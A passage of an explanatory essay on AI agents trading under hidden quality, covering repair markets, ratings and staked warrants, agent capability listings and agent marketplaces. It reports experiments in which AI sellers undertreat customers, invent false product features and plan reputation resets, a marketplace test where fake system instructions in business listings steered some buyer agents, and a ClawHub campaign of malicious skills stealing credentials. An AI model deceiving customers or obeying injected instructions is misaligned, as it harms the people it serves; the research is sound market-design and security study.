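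The human markets earned 14.3 a round, of which about 1.7 was what sellers received for staying out. Without it they earned roughly 12.5, also more than the 10.7 that AI markets with no goal would have earned with an even mix. This fits the finding that human sellers undertreated less.

Verifiability also helped AI customers whatever mix of faults they happened to have, because a seller who does a small repair can no longer charge the price of a big one. It didn't make the sellers honest, but it lowered the average price paid to sellers with no goal from 4.66 to 2.70. A customer whom such sellers always undertreat can then expect to earn 2.30, which is more than they would get by staying out of the market.

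### Nobody better to choose

The problem in this market is moral hazard rather than adverse selection, although it looks like a market for lemons when customers stay at home for fear of a bad repair. The four AI sellers are copies of one model with the same costs and the same goal, so there are no better sellers for low prices to drive out. Customers don't know what needs fixing, and a seller finds out only after a customer has accepted its prices. The seller mainly hides what it does next. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, an article on vehicle inspections in California, also uses the term moral hazard, because sellers gain by shading their reports of the buyer's condition.

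A test that picks out good sellers would be useless here, because any copy that passed it would have the same incentives as the rest. Liability works because it removes the option of leaving a fault unrepaired.

But moral hazard doesn't explain everything the agents did. The selfish sellers with equal mark-ups planned to undertreat customers even though this earned them no extra profit. As with the AI teams that failed to test their sepsis program, the cause may be the model's habits rather than its incentives.

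Human sellers differ in honesty, so their customers face adverse selection as well. Repairs cost an honest seller 4 on average and a cheat 2, so a cheat can charge less and still make a profit. Undertreatment among people was higher when sellers competed (73 per cent, compared with 53 per cent without competition), but the difference is not statistically significant.

### When liability is hard to enforce

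Liability succeeded with people and both AI models, but Dulleck and colleagues warn that it is hard to impose in real markets. A court must be able to tell whether the seller solved the problem. A patient knows whether the pain has gone, but can't easily prove it. The result may also depend on the customer, who might ignore the doctor's advice and then blame the treatment.

Real diagnoses are uncertain, so an honest seller sometimes fails. Suppose a seller's diagnosis of a small fault is right nine times out of ten. If the seller has to pay more than 40 for a failed repair, it does better to spend an extra 4 on a big repair every time, so liability replaces undertreatment with overtreatment.

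### Publishing the seller's goal

An AI seller's goal is written down, so in principle a customer could read it before choosing a seller. Erlei tested this with human sellers and customers. The sellers could set prices and choose repairs themselves, or leave both to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one version the model always maximised the seller's payoff, and in the other the seller chose one of the four goals. Customers always saw which sellers had delegated, and some groups also saw the goal.

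Most sellers delegated, and more did so when they could choose the goal. They most often chose their own payoff or the total payoff, while a fifth chose fairness. With no rules, efficiency was 0.74 in markets where customers could see the chosen goals. It was about 0.52 when the goals were hidden or always selfish, and 0.61 in a separate experiment without AI. Efficiency here is a market's income as a share of the most it could earn, so these figures are not comparable with those of Dulleck and colleagues.

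When customers could see the AI sellers' goals, the share who chose a selfish seller fell from 53 to 11 per cent, and the share who chose one that maximised the total payoff rose from 20 to 58 per cent. The selfish seller's prices were lower, at 3 for a small repair and 5 for a large one instead of 4 and 8. But it always did the small repair and charged 5, so its customers earned nothing on average. The other seller fixed every car, and even a customer who always paid 8 would earn 2.

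Sellers have reason to resist such openness. They earned most, 1.9 each, when the AI was selfish and customers couldn't see its goal, compared with 1.5 when sellers chose the goal and customers saw it. Sellers also chose the goal without knowing that customers might see it, and the experimenter ensured that the published goal was the real one. Erlei points out that without enforcement a selfish seller would claim to care about its customers, so customers couldn't rely on published goals. To prevent this, a regulator could inspect the AI's instructions, or hardware attestation could verify them as well as the model.

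Customers would also need to know how a model acts on its instructions. In Erlei's markets with AI agents on both sides, Claude 3.5 Sonnet planned to undertreat about half of the big faults even when its goal was fairness and repairs were verifiable, while GPT-5.1 almost never did so with the same goal.

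## Online selling: AI sellers, customer ratings and staked claims

Online shoppers usually can't inspect a product before they pay for it. Once it arrives, they can tell whether the seller cheated them, unlike the motorist who can't tell whether he needed a new starter motor. They can then warn others through the ratings that marketplaces such as eBay and Amazon publish. Ratings keep a seller honest if a bad one would cost it more in later sales than it would gain by cheating.

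A marketplace can also let sellers offer a warrant, which is money that a seller stakes on a claim and loses if a buyer shows that the claim is false. Researchers have tested ratings and warrants in simulated markets where language models are the sellers.

### What a good name is worth

Suppose a seller makes one sale per period. It earns 4 on a good product, 6 on a poor product passed off as good, and 1 on a poor product sold as poor. If it cheats, buyers find out and from then on buy only openly poor products from it. Cheating therefore earns the seller 2 more today but costs it 3 in every later period.

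Let d be the value to the seller today of an income of 1 next period. Staying honest is worth 4/(1 − d), and cheating is worth 6 + d/(1 − d), so honesty is worth at least as much as cheating if d is at least 0.4. The seller may value future income less than today's because it is impatient or because it may soon go out of business. A fully patient seller with a 50% chance of closing after each period has a d of 0.5, so it would stay honest.

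Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that sellers can maintain quality without help from the courts if good products sell for enough above cost, because a seller who cheats loses that margin. If a price cut of 2 reduced the margins on good products from 4 and 6 to 2 and 4, the threshold for d would rise from 0.4 to two thirds. If honest sales of good products earned only 1, the seller would have nothing to lose by cheating. Carl Shapiro added in 1983 that a newcomer has to sell good products before buyers know they are good. The higher margin later repays that investment.

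Reputation also works less well when ratings are slow to appear. If they take an extra period, a cheat earns 6 twice before buyers react, and the threshold rises from 0.4 to about 0.63.

### Last sales and fresh starts

As in the sixteen-round repair market, reputation can fail when everyone knows which round is the last, because a seller making its last sale has no future income to protect.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 study of eBay by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, in which sellers' negative feedback rose by 44 per cent before they left the site. Some sellers may have cheated because they planned to leave, while others may have left because their feedback had got worse for some other reason.

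Free new identities do even more damage. If buyers trust newcomers, a seller can cheat, change its name and cheat again. It then earns 6 every period instead of the 4 it would earn honestly, so cheating is more profitable however patient the seller is.

Buyers could respond by trusting no seller in its first period, so that newcomers can sell only openly poor products. A cheat who keeps changing names then alternates between earning 6 and 1, and honesty pays if d is at least two thirds. But honest newcomers also lose 3 in their first period.

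Another approach is to compensate cheated buyers. Lei and colleagues also cite a 2016 eBay study by Xiang Hui and others as evidence that externally enforced buyer protection can leave buyers and sellers better off than ratings alone. Refunds work even when a seller is about to quit the market or has changed its name, as long as someone can make it pay.

### Ten sellers and ten buyers

Lei and colleagues built a simulation called TruthMarketTwin, in which ten AI sellers trade with ten AI buyers for ten rounds. All of them run on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers instructed the sellers to maximise profit and the buyers to get as much value as they can.

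In each round, a seller decides how many good and poor products to make and how to advertise them. A good product costs $4 to make and a poor one $2. The marketplace sets the price at $8 for products advertised as good and $3 for those advertised as poor. A good product is worth $12 to a buyer and a poor one $4. Buyers see the advertised quality, the price and the seller's ratings. After buying, they learn the true quality and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which other agents see after a delay. Later in the game, sellers can reset their reputation.

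In half of the comparison, sellers can attach a warrant to a listing, staking $8 on a claim that the product is good. A buyer who receives a poor product can pay $1 to challenge the claim, and then receives the stake. The simulation has access to the product's true quality, so it always settles the challenge correctly.

| What the seller does | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a good product as good | 4 | 4 |
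| Sells a poor product as poor | 1 | 1 |
| Sells a poor product as good | 6 | −4 |
| Does so with a warrant and loses a challenge | −2 | 3 |

A warrant costs an honest seller nothing, because the seller gets the stake back. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, a cheating seller earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns when p is above one quarter. Cheated buyers have good reason to challenge, since they pay $1 to do so and receive $8.

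The threshold of one quarter comes from comparing single sales, but sellers in the simulation also have a production budget of $18 per round. An honest seller can spend it on four good products and one poor one, advertise them truthfully and earn $17, whereas a cheat can make nine poor products and earn $54 by selling them as good. If the stakes don't come out of the budget, buyers would have to challenge more than half of the false claims to make cheating less profitable than honesty. The budget also makes ratings a weaker deterrent, because an exposed seller could still earn $9 a round from poor products advertised as poor. Honesty would then pay only if d were at least 0.82.

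### Choosing to make a lemon

If buyers in the ratings-only market expected sellers to cheat, they would refuse everything advertised as good, and sellers would make only poor products and sell them as poor. Lei and colleagues compare this outcome to Akerlof's market for lemons, where owners of good used cars can't change the cars' quality and keep them off the market. But sellers in the ratings-only market choose the quality of their products, so good products disappear because nobody makes them. This is closer to moral hazard, although the seller makes the hidden choice before the sale rather than after it.

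A remedy therefore has to make good products worth producing, and in theory a warrant does this. If buyers accept claims of good quality only with a warrant and challenge every false claim, an honest seller earns 4 per good product. A seller who lies about quality loses 2 with a warrant and finds no buyer without one. The warrant is then a signal that separates true claims from false ones, even in the last round.

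### Fewer false claims

Lei and colleagues ran each market five times. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the totals per run.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Poor products sold as good | 45.8 ± 21.5 | 14.0 ± 9.4 |
| Good products sold as good | 216.0 ± 46.0 | 364.6 ± 15.6 |
| Poor products sold as poor | 95.2 ± 42.0 | 83.0 ± 43.2 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776.0 ± 258.6 | 1,485.4 ± 72.0 |
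| Sellers' total profit | 1,234.0 ± 46.7 | 1,625.4 ± 37.6 |

Misrepresented sales fell by more than two thirds. The difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but five runs are too few to estimate its size precisely.

Ratings had little chance to work in the simulation. Buyers had so much money that they bought every product on offer, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. Sellers still passed up some profitable cheating, perhaps because they had read in their instructions that a better rating might attract more buyers.

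It is also unclear how the warrant reduced cheating. Each misrepresented product earns 6 if nobody successfully challenges it and loses 2 if somebody does. The reported profits match the numbers of products sold only if every misrepresented product earned 6. So sellers may have left these products without a warrant, buyers may not have challenged them, or the totals may leave out the penalties.

Warrants were voluntary, and buyers also bought products without them. A seller could therefore cheat without a warrant and earn as much as in the ratings-only market. Sellers did this much less often than they could have, so a change in what was profitable can't alone explain the drop in cheating. GPT-4o may have responded to the instructions, which in the warrant market describe the rewards for honest advertising and the penalties for false claims.

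Most of the buyers' extra gain came from a larger supply of good products. The additional good products contributed 594 of the 709 increase and the drop in misrepresented ones contributed 127, offset slightly by a loss from fewer openly poor products. Sellers in the ratings-only market spent about 64 per cent of their production budgets, compared with 92 per cent in the warrant market. Buyers bought everything in both markets, so stronger demand can't explain the difference, although Lei and colleagues suggest that buyers treated warrants as a sign of credibility.

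### News of a price war

To test how pressure affected the markets, Lei and colleagues started some runs with a message to the sellers about higher platform fees, a price war among competitors or an urgent loan payment. The table shows how many poor products the sellers then sold as good.

| Message to sellers | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 ± 21.5 | 14.0 ± 9.4 |
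| Higher fees | 7.4 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 ± 6.6 | 8.0 ± 7.8 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 ± 8.4 | 1.0 ± 2.2 |

After news of a price war, the warrant barely reduced deception. Lei and colleagues think warrants are weakest when pressure reduces profit margins. But the news didn't reduce margins, because the marketplace kept prices fixed and honest sellers still earned 4 on each good product.

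Even a real price war wouldn't change the warrant's threshold of challenging a quarter of false claims, because making a poor product instead of a good one saves $2 at any price and the stake is still $8. A price war should weaken reputation, because sellers would have less future profit to lose. With so few false claims and so much variation between runs, the price-war result may also be due to chance.

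The other surprise is that sellers cheated far less in runs with any of the three kinds of bad news than with no news. Sellers in these runs could also message one another, which may have changed their behavior more than the news did. The runs therefore don't show whether financial pressure makes AI sellers more or less honest.

### Asking sellers whether they would cheat

In separate ratings-only runs, Lei and colleagues asked every seller in every round about five ways to exploit the rating system. Every seller said it would switch to poor quality in the last round, and 63 per cent of answers favoured discarding a bad reputation and starting again. Fewer favoured selling poor products before buyers had any ratings (43 per cent), cutting prices to build a rating quickly (23 per cent) or cheating while ratings were delayed (16 per cent).

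These answers are weak evidence that the sellers came up with such plans themselves, because each question described an opportunity and offered exploiting it as one of two choices. In the question about the last round, sellers had to imagine that the market was about to close and their reputation would disappear. The one about starting again described them as having many bad reviews because of "past fraudulent behavior", whatever their actual record. Another was about cutting prices, which sellers couldn't do.

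The questions may also have affected the sellers' behavior. Sellers listed an average of 131.6 misrepresented products in the runs with questions and 45.8 in the ratings-only runs used for the comparison with warrants. Lei and colleagues kept the questions out of the sellers' memory to prevent this, so the two sets of runs may have differed in some other way. Running the same market with and without the questions would show whether the questions caused the difference.

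The sellers' behavior in the comparison runs doesn't match their stated plans for the last round. The ten sellers together made about 48 poor products in the first round and only 10 to 13 in each later round, including the last, when their budgets would have covered 90. There was no general shift to poor quality at the end, although Lei and colleagues found that sellers' written reasoning about false listings turned more to deception in the last three rounds.

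In the runs with questions, sellers reset their reputations an average of 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller.

### When people do the buying

Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, tested warrants with 250 human participants over about 5,000 rounds of product sales. The buyers were people, and language models wrote the sellers' advertisements. The AI sellers deceived buyers, and warrants limited the deception. Lei and colleagues add that warrants raised honest sellers' profits. These results suggest that neither the deception nor the benefit of warrants depends on the buyers being AI.

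A companion working paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), gives more detail on how human buyers behave. It also had 250 participants, but its sellers followed fixed scripts. Some were always honest, some always cheated, and others sold good products until they had won buyers' trust. Sellers could change their brand name for free. Participants played up to seven rounds. In each round, they saw seven products, all advertised as good, and could buy up to three.

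Buyers favoured products with warrants. The estimates imply that, with ratings equal, a product sold about 37 per cent of the time when warrants were unavailable. When they were available, products with a warrant sold 49 per cent of the time and those without one sold 19 per cent. The absence of a warrant therefore counted against a product, as it would in a separating equilibrium. In TruthMarketTwin, by contrast, the AI buyers bought every product, with or without a warrant.

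But buyers as a group were worse off with warrants. Prices were fixed at 12 for a product with a warrant and 10 for one without, and buyers had the same amount of money in both markets. Sales were 11.4 per cent lower with warrants. A good product was worth 14 to a buyer, so its buyer gained 2 if it had a warrant and 4 if it didn't. An unwarranted product was the better purchase only if at least three quarters of such products were good. Honest sellers got their stakes back, so the warrant cost them nothing and the extra 2 was a transfer to them from buyers.

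Some buyers also challenged true claims in the hope of winning the stake. They always lost their fee, because the experiment judged every claim correctly. A real jury would make mistakes. With the amounts used in TruthMarketTwin, a buyer pays $1 for a chance at $8. If juries wrongly rejected more than one true claim in eight, buyers would gain on average by challenging every warranted product they bought.

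### Newer sellers

GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones may behave differently. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four somewhat newer models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, act as merchants selling products from real catalogues. The merchants couldn't choose a product's quality, but they could invent features for it. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80 per cent of the features they added were false, even though they had been instructed to be honest. When the same models acted as buyers and saw two listings for the same product, they chose the one with invented features at least 80 per cent of the time.

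Yang and colleagues then lowered a seller's rating in response to complaints, which reduced the seller's sales. Some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so the researchers counted only complaints above the usual rate of such mistakes. Honest sellers lost no sales under this rule, compared with 9 per cent under a simple penalty for every complaint.

The penalty protected buyers by steering them away from dishonest sellers, but by itself it hardly changed how much the sellers lied. They lied much less when a note after each drop in rating also reminded them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider their behavior. When this reminder stayed in the seller's memory, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in two open models, and by 17 and 34 in two closed ones.

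Klein and Leffler assume that a seller connects its lost sales with its own cheating, but these models apparently needed a specific reminder to do so. Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest. A generic reminder at the same moments had no effect, so the wording mattered. But when the specific reminder appeared in every round, sellers who faced no penalty also became honest, so it may have worked partly as an instruction.

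Newer models may deceive in ways that a warrant doesn't cover. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that models including GPT-5.5 rarely lied outright when they bargained with private information, but often misled the other side or withheld useful facts. A seller that stakes money only on the literal truth of its claims can mislead buyers in these ways without risking that money.

None of these experiments repeats the comparison between ratings and warrants with newer models. Such a test would be more informative if buyers could not afford everything, because ratings and warrants could then affect which sellers make a sale.

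### Ratings that a cheat can buy

AI makes it easier to run many shops under different names. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers, where one dishonest operator controlled some of the sellers. The operator advertised bad cars as better ones. When fewer than 30 per cent of the recent votes on one of its sellers were positive, it replaced that seller with a new one whose rating started at 80 per cent.

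The buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all newer than GPT-4o. The operator took less than 5 per cent of the revenue when it controlled three of the twelve sellers, and 10 to 17 per cent, depending on the buyers' model, when it controlled nine. The buyers avoided most of the fraud but missed many warnings in the ratings. With six dishonest sellers, telling Gemini buyers to check whether the price, description and reputation were consistent cut the operator's share by about 30 per cent. The experiment doesn't show whether newer models would choose to cheat as sellers, because its design required the operator to cheat.

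An operator can also give itself good ratings. In open markets where AI agents pay one another for services, it can pass money between its own accounts and lose only the transaction fees. According to *Anduin* (2026), this can shift a seller's median score for as little as $0.0027. A list of approved sellers is harder to manipulate, but somebody has to vet each one.

An older method, also called Bazaar, works out how much money could flow from the buyer to the seller along chains of past payments between accounts, and flags any sale larger than that amount. Suppose fifty fake accounts have paid one another thousands of dollars but have sold only $20 worth of goods to anyone else. The method would flag an outside buyer's $500 purchase from one of them, however good that account's ratings were. It would also flag a purchase from a new honest seller, because that seller has no payment history.

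A warrant can help that newcomer, because the staked money backs a particular claim rather than the seller's reputation. In the experiment with scripted sellers, products with a warrant made their first sale about three rounds sooner. A cheat who changes names after every sale still risks losing the stake each time, as long as somebody can establish what the buyer received.

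## AI agents hiring AI agents: advertised skill and actual skill

An AI agent with a large job can hand parts of it to other agents, including ones run by strangers. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, gives the example of an agent reviewing a contract. It searches a public directory for another agent that can summarise the indemnity clauses, which set out who must compensate whom for a loss. The agent it finds runs on a small, cheap model and within seconds returns a clear, well-organised summary that mixes up the two sides of the contract. No error message appears, and the mistake goes into the finished review.

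### What a listing contains

Two standards make this kind of delegation possible. The AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024. A program that uses it publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the required format for its inputs and outputs. Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025. An agent that uses it publishes a "card" listing its skills. Public directories collect these listings for other agents to search.

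A listing contains what a caller needs to use a skill. Mittal points out that neither standard has a field for how often the result is right, whether accuracy drops on long documents, what evidence supports the claim or when it goes out of date. A reliable agent and an unreliable one can therefore publish identical listings.

### Why pay to be reliable?

Mittal argues that this is a market for lemons. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 to a caller and a wrong one nothing. Careful agents are right 92 per cent of the time and careless ones 55 per cent, and being careful costs an extra 10 cents per task. Callers who could tell the two kinds apart would pay up to 92 cents for a careful agent and 55 cents for a careless one.

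If callers can't tell careful agents from careless ones and half the agents are careful, an average answer is worth 73.5 cents, and every agent can charge that much. A careful agent keeps 63.5 cents after paying for its extra care, while a careless one keeps all 73.5. Each agent therefore does better by being careless, whatever the others do. Eventually all the agents are careless and callers pay 55 cents, even though care would have added 37 cents of value to each answer and cost only 10 cents.

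As with the online sellers who chose to make poor products, this is closer to moral hazard than to adverse selection. Mittal also considers agents whose quality is fixed, as in Akerlof's used-car market. If careful agents could earn 80 cents per task elsewhere, they would leave when callers offered 73.5 cents, but if they could earn only 70 cents elsewhere, they would stay, and good and bad agents would work at the same price. Mittal's claim that the bad outcome is the only stable one in such a market is therefore too strong, though it holds if agents choose how careful to be and callers never find out which ones were careful.

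### Three steps at 85 per cent

Errors accumulate when the hired agent hires another. In a longer version of Mittal's example, one agent extracts the obligations from the contract, a second summarises the clauses and a third resolves the cross-references. If each agent is right 85 per cent of the time and the final answer needs all three to be right, the final answer is right about 61 per cent of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85).

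This calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. The final answer would be right 85 per cent of the time if all three agents always failed on the same contracts, and 55 per cent of the time if no two ever failed on the same contract. Agents that share training data tend to fail on the same inputs, so a chain of them may do better than 61 per cent. But shared errors also make a second opinion less useful, because the second agent may repeat the first one's mistake.

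Checking each step helps. If a check caught half of the errors at every step and someone corrected them, each step would be right 92.5 per cent of the time and the whole chain 79 per cent. Mittal's formula counts every caught error as a right answer, which overstates accuracy if nobody can fix the error.

### Agents that believe their own claims

Mittal took no measurements on a live system. In the accompanying simulation, which uses no language models, the market collapses within a few rounds. Mittal set the agents' reliability in advance and acknowledges that the simulation can only illustrate the proofs.

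The theory also does not fit well with the fault that Mittal considers typical of these networks, an agent that is sincerely wrong about its own ability. In the formal model, agents know how reliable they are and exaggerate when doing so benefits them. Incentives to be honest would not correct an agent that already believes its own claim. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) cites research showing that language models' stated confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy, so such honest mistakes are probably common.

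Incentives may still matter, because a developer decides whether to test an agent before listing it. If an inflated claim carries no penalty, the developer has little reason to find out that it is inflated.

A caller that uses the same agent every day can also check some of its answers and drop it if too many are wrong. Checking is easy when the answer is a computer program that can be run against tests. Careful agents then earn repeat business, and the market need not collapse. Mittal's argument is strongest for one-off tasks whose answers are hard to check, such as the indemnity summary.

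### Making a false claim expensive

Mittal proposes adding evidence to the listings. An agent's listing might give the share of summaries it gets right on a test, such as about 91 per cent, along with the test's name, size and date, the model version tested, and a note that accuracy falls on texts longer than 8,000 tokens. The claim would expire after 30 days. Evidence that others can reproduce is harder to fake than a percentage alone, which makes it a signal in Spence's sense.

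Callers could also send an agent a task whose answer they already know. Having every caller test every agent would be wasteful, so an independent tester could test each agent once and sign the result. Callers would then have to trust the tester, whom an agent's owner might bribe. Mittal proposes that testers publish the full record of a public test, so that anyone can rerun it, and put up a bond that they lose if their results are found to be inflated. Rerunning the test would expose invented results, but it would not show whether the questions favored the agent.

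If the owner put a new model behind an old listing, the earlier evidence would no longer count. But someone would have to notice the change, and the resellers who substituted one language model for another did not announce it.

These remedies work if an agent loses more by overclaiming than it gains. Suppose a tester charges $1 per attempt for a test of 20 new tasks, and certifies agents that get at least 17 right. An agent that gets 92 per cent of such tasks right passes on 93 per cent of attempts, so a certificate costs it about $1.08 on average. An agent that gets 55 per cent right passes about once in 200 attempts, so it would spend about $200 on average.

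In the earlier example, a careless agent that was mistaken for a careful one would earn an extra 37 cents per task. It would have to do about 550 tasks before its certificate expired to gain $200. Many agents will never get that much work, but a popular one might get it in a day, so the tester would need a longer test, a higher fee or an earlier expiry date. If attempts were free, a careless agent could keep trying until it passed.

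### Betting on the answer

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) instead analyses a market in which agents bid for each task. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform, does the task and collects a reward that depends on the quality of its response. This resembles Holmström's worker who rents the job and keeps whatever it brings in.

Suppose agents bid for a task that pays $1 for a right answer. A careful agent spends 12 cents on the task and is right 92 per cent of the time, so it can bid up to 80 cents without expecting a loss. A careless agent spends 2 cents and is right 55 per cent of the time, so it can bid up to 53 cents. The careful agent can therefore win without anyone having to believe its listing. A careless agent that thought it was right 95 per cent of the time might bid 85 cents and win, but it would then lose an average of 32 cents per task,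 which would give its owner a good reason to investigate.

In the worst case, this kind of auction loses about 37 per cent of the value that the best assignment of tasks would create. The loss was often much smaller in simulations based on a large set of answers from real models. But someone still has to judge the answers, which is also the hard part of using an indemnity clause.

### A job market for AI agents

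Chiu and colleagues built a simulated freelance site called AI-Work to see how agents behave when clients can't observe their skill. The simulation draws on a position paper by Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, which describes agents with both hidden ability and hidden effort, such as the amount of computing they put into a job. AI-Work leaves out hidden effort because Chiu and colleagues thought moral hazard too hard to measure in a simulation. Its agents choose in each round whether to bid for jobs or train, but not how much effort to put into a job, so AI-Work can't show whether they would cut corners.

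Every agent starts with a skill of 0.4 out of 1 in each type of task. A round of training closes a tenth of the gap between its skill and 1. The quality of its work equals its skill, plus or minus a small random amount. Clients see an agent's reputation and its price, and the platform ranks bids on both. With the standard settings, an agent with a reputation of 0.5 has to bid about half the price of one with a reputation of 0.8 to rank equally.

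Reputation depends mostly on recent work, so a good reputation fades within a few jobs. For an agent with a long record, the latest result, all its earlier results, and the recent average for all agents doing that type of task each count for a third.

Skill is only partly hidden, however, because the platform measures an agent's exact skill whenever it trains and uses the result to update its reputation. An agent that bids but wins nothing also gets a free round of training. The simulated market therefore already has the kind of cheap, honest tester that Mittal wants to add to real markets.

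Eight language models competed with one another and with two agents that followed fixed rules. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 rounds each.

| Model | Share of earnings | Average winning bid, as a share of the client's budget | Rounds spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 55% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 74% | 2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 13.0% | 78% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.7% | 87% | 11% |
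| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 73% | 13% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 9.9% | 79% | 6% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.6% | 76% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 86% | 0% |

Results varied so much between runs that the ranking of the leading models means little. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did well by bidding low. Llama 4 Maverick never trained and earned less than both fixed-rule agents.

Pay fell further when agents could see what others had charged. In the last ten rounds, winning bids averaged 71 per cent of the budget when prices were secret and 61 per cent when the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices. The drop occurred in all ten versions of the market that Chiu and colleagues tried. Paying agents according to the quality of their work roughly doubled clients' average benefit. It also led agents to train more on average, though not in every version.

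An AI agent can take several jobs at once, so a few agents could end up with most of the work. Chiu and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents get the same amount of work and close to 1 when one agent gets everything. It was 0.70 with one type of task and 0.24 with 64 types, because with more types, different agents could build reputations for different tasks. The agents in this test acted at random, so the concentration came from the rules of the market rather than from the language models' strategies.

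AI-Work provides little evidence about newcomers because no agents join after the start. Chiu and colleagues cite research finding that early reviews greatly affected human freelancers' later opportunities. They suggest that platforms could give agents with weaker reputations a better chance of being matched with clients, but did not test this.

In a test, agents instructed to think about their own ability earned 15 per cent of the market on average, compared with 10 per cent for the others. Developers may therefore have a reason to correct their agents' overconfidence, at least in a market where poor work soon damages an agent's reputation.

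### Taking the first offer

Good work is profitable only if buyers also compare what sellers offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents do this in a simulated market built at Microsoft, where they bought meals or building work for customers from agents that represented businesses. The buyers searched a catalogue, exchanged messages with businesses and paid for one of the offers they received. When the search returned the three businesses that best matched a request, the top models got their customers nearly as much value as possible.

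But the buyers accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model, without waiting to compare it with others. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1, the model most willing to look further, chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent of the time. When the search for restaurants returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

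If buyers take the first acceptable offer, a business gains more by replying quickly than by improving its work. Buyers may then fail to reward good work even when they could easily have seen that it was good, which is a different problem from the one Mittal describes.

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses add false claims to their descriptions, including awards they had not won, invented reviews and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Other businesses added fake system instructions telling the buyer to choose them. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid more to businesses with invented awards and reviews. These two models and GPT-4o often made all their payments to businesses that used fake instructions.

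Ignoring false claims protects a buyer, but it doesn't help an honest business with a real award stand out. The experiment included no genuine awards, so it doesn't show whether the stronger models can recognise them. Buyers and sellers also had no chance to learn from earlier deals, so a business that disappointed its customers faced no consequences later.

Newer tests still have to account for the order in which options are listed. *PriceBench* (2026), which examines how AI agents weigh price, quality and brand when booking, draws conclusions about a model's preferences only after confirming that the model doesn't simply take the first option. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measured how much more a seller could charge an AI shopper by adding marketing phrases. The shoppers responded to only some of the phrases, and they strongly favoured whichever option came first.

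### A directory of mostly empty listings

ERC-8004, in use since January 2026, is a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent, and clients can post feedback about it. The standard also provides for independent checks of agents' work, much like Mittal's testers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that by mid-May nobody had put these checks into operation on the three blockchains it studied.

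| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid listing and a working service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left without those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The rules forbid owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can open another account and use it to rate them. The median cost of posting a review was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. According to *AgentValve* (2026), more than 98 per cent of the feedback came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. *AgentValve* proposes limiting payments to an agent by how much trust honest agents have extended to its part of the network. As with the older Bazaar method, opening more fake accounts would not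 raise the limit.

These percentages imply that only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registered agents offered a service that a caller could reach. Most of the others were placeholders that had never offered anything, so the low number doesn't mean that good agents had left.

### Malicious add-ons

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that users can extend with add-ons called skills, many of which come from a marketplace called ClawHub. A skill is a folder of instructions for the agent to follow, sometimes with programs for it to run, so a malicious skill can do whatever the agent has permission to do.

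In February 2026, Koi Security disclosed a campaign to fill ClawHub with malicious skills. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), investigators traced at least 1,184 of them to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers chose names similar to those of popular skills and inflated the download counts and ratings so that their versions appeared above the real ones. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. To publish on ClawHub, the attackers needed only an account at least a week old.

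Counts of malicious skills vary with the study and its method. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study of 98,380 skills from public directories that confirmed 157 of them, about one in 630, as malicious by observing their behavior. *Technical Report* (2026) describes a manual check of suspicious skills on ClawHub that confirmed 76 as malicious. That total includes copies, because attackers often republish the same skill under a new name.

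### Are good suppliers leaving?

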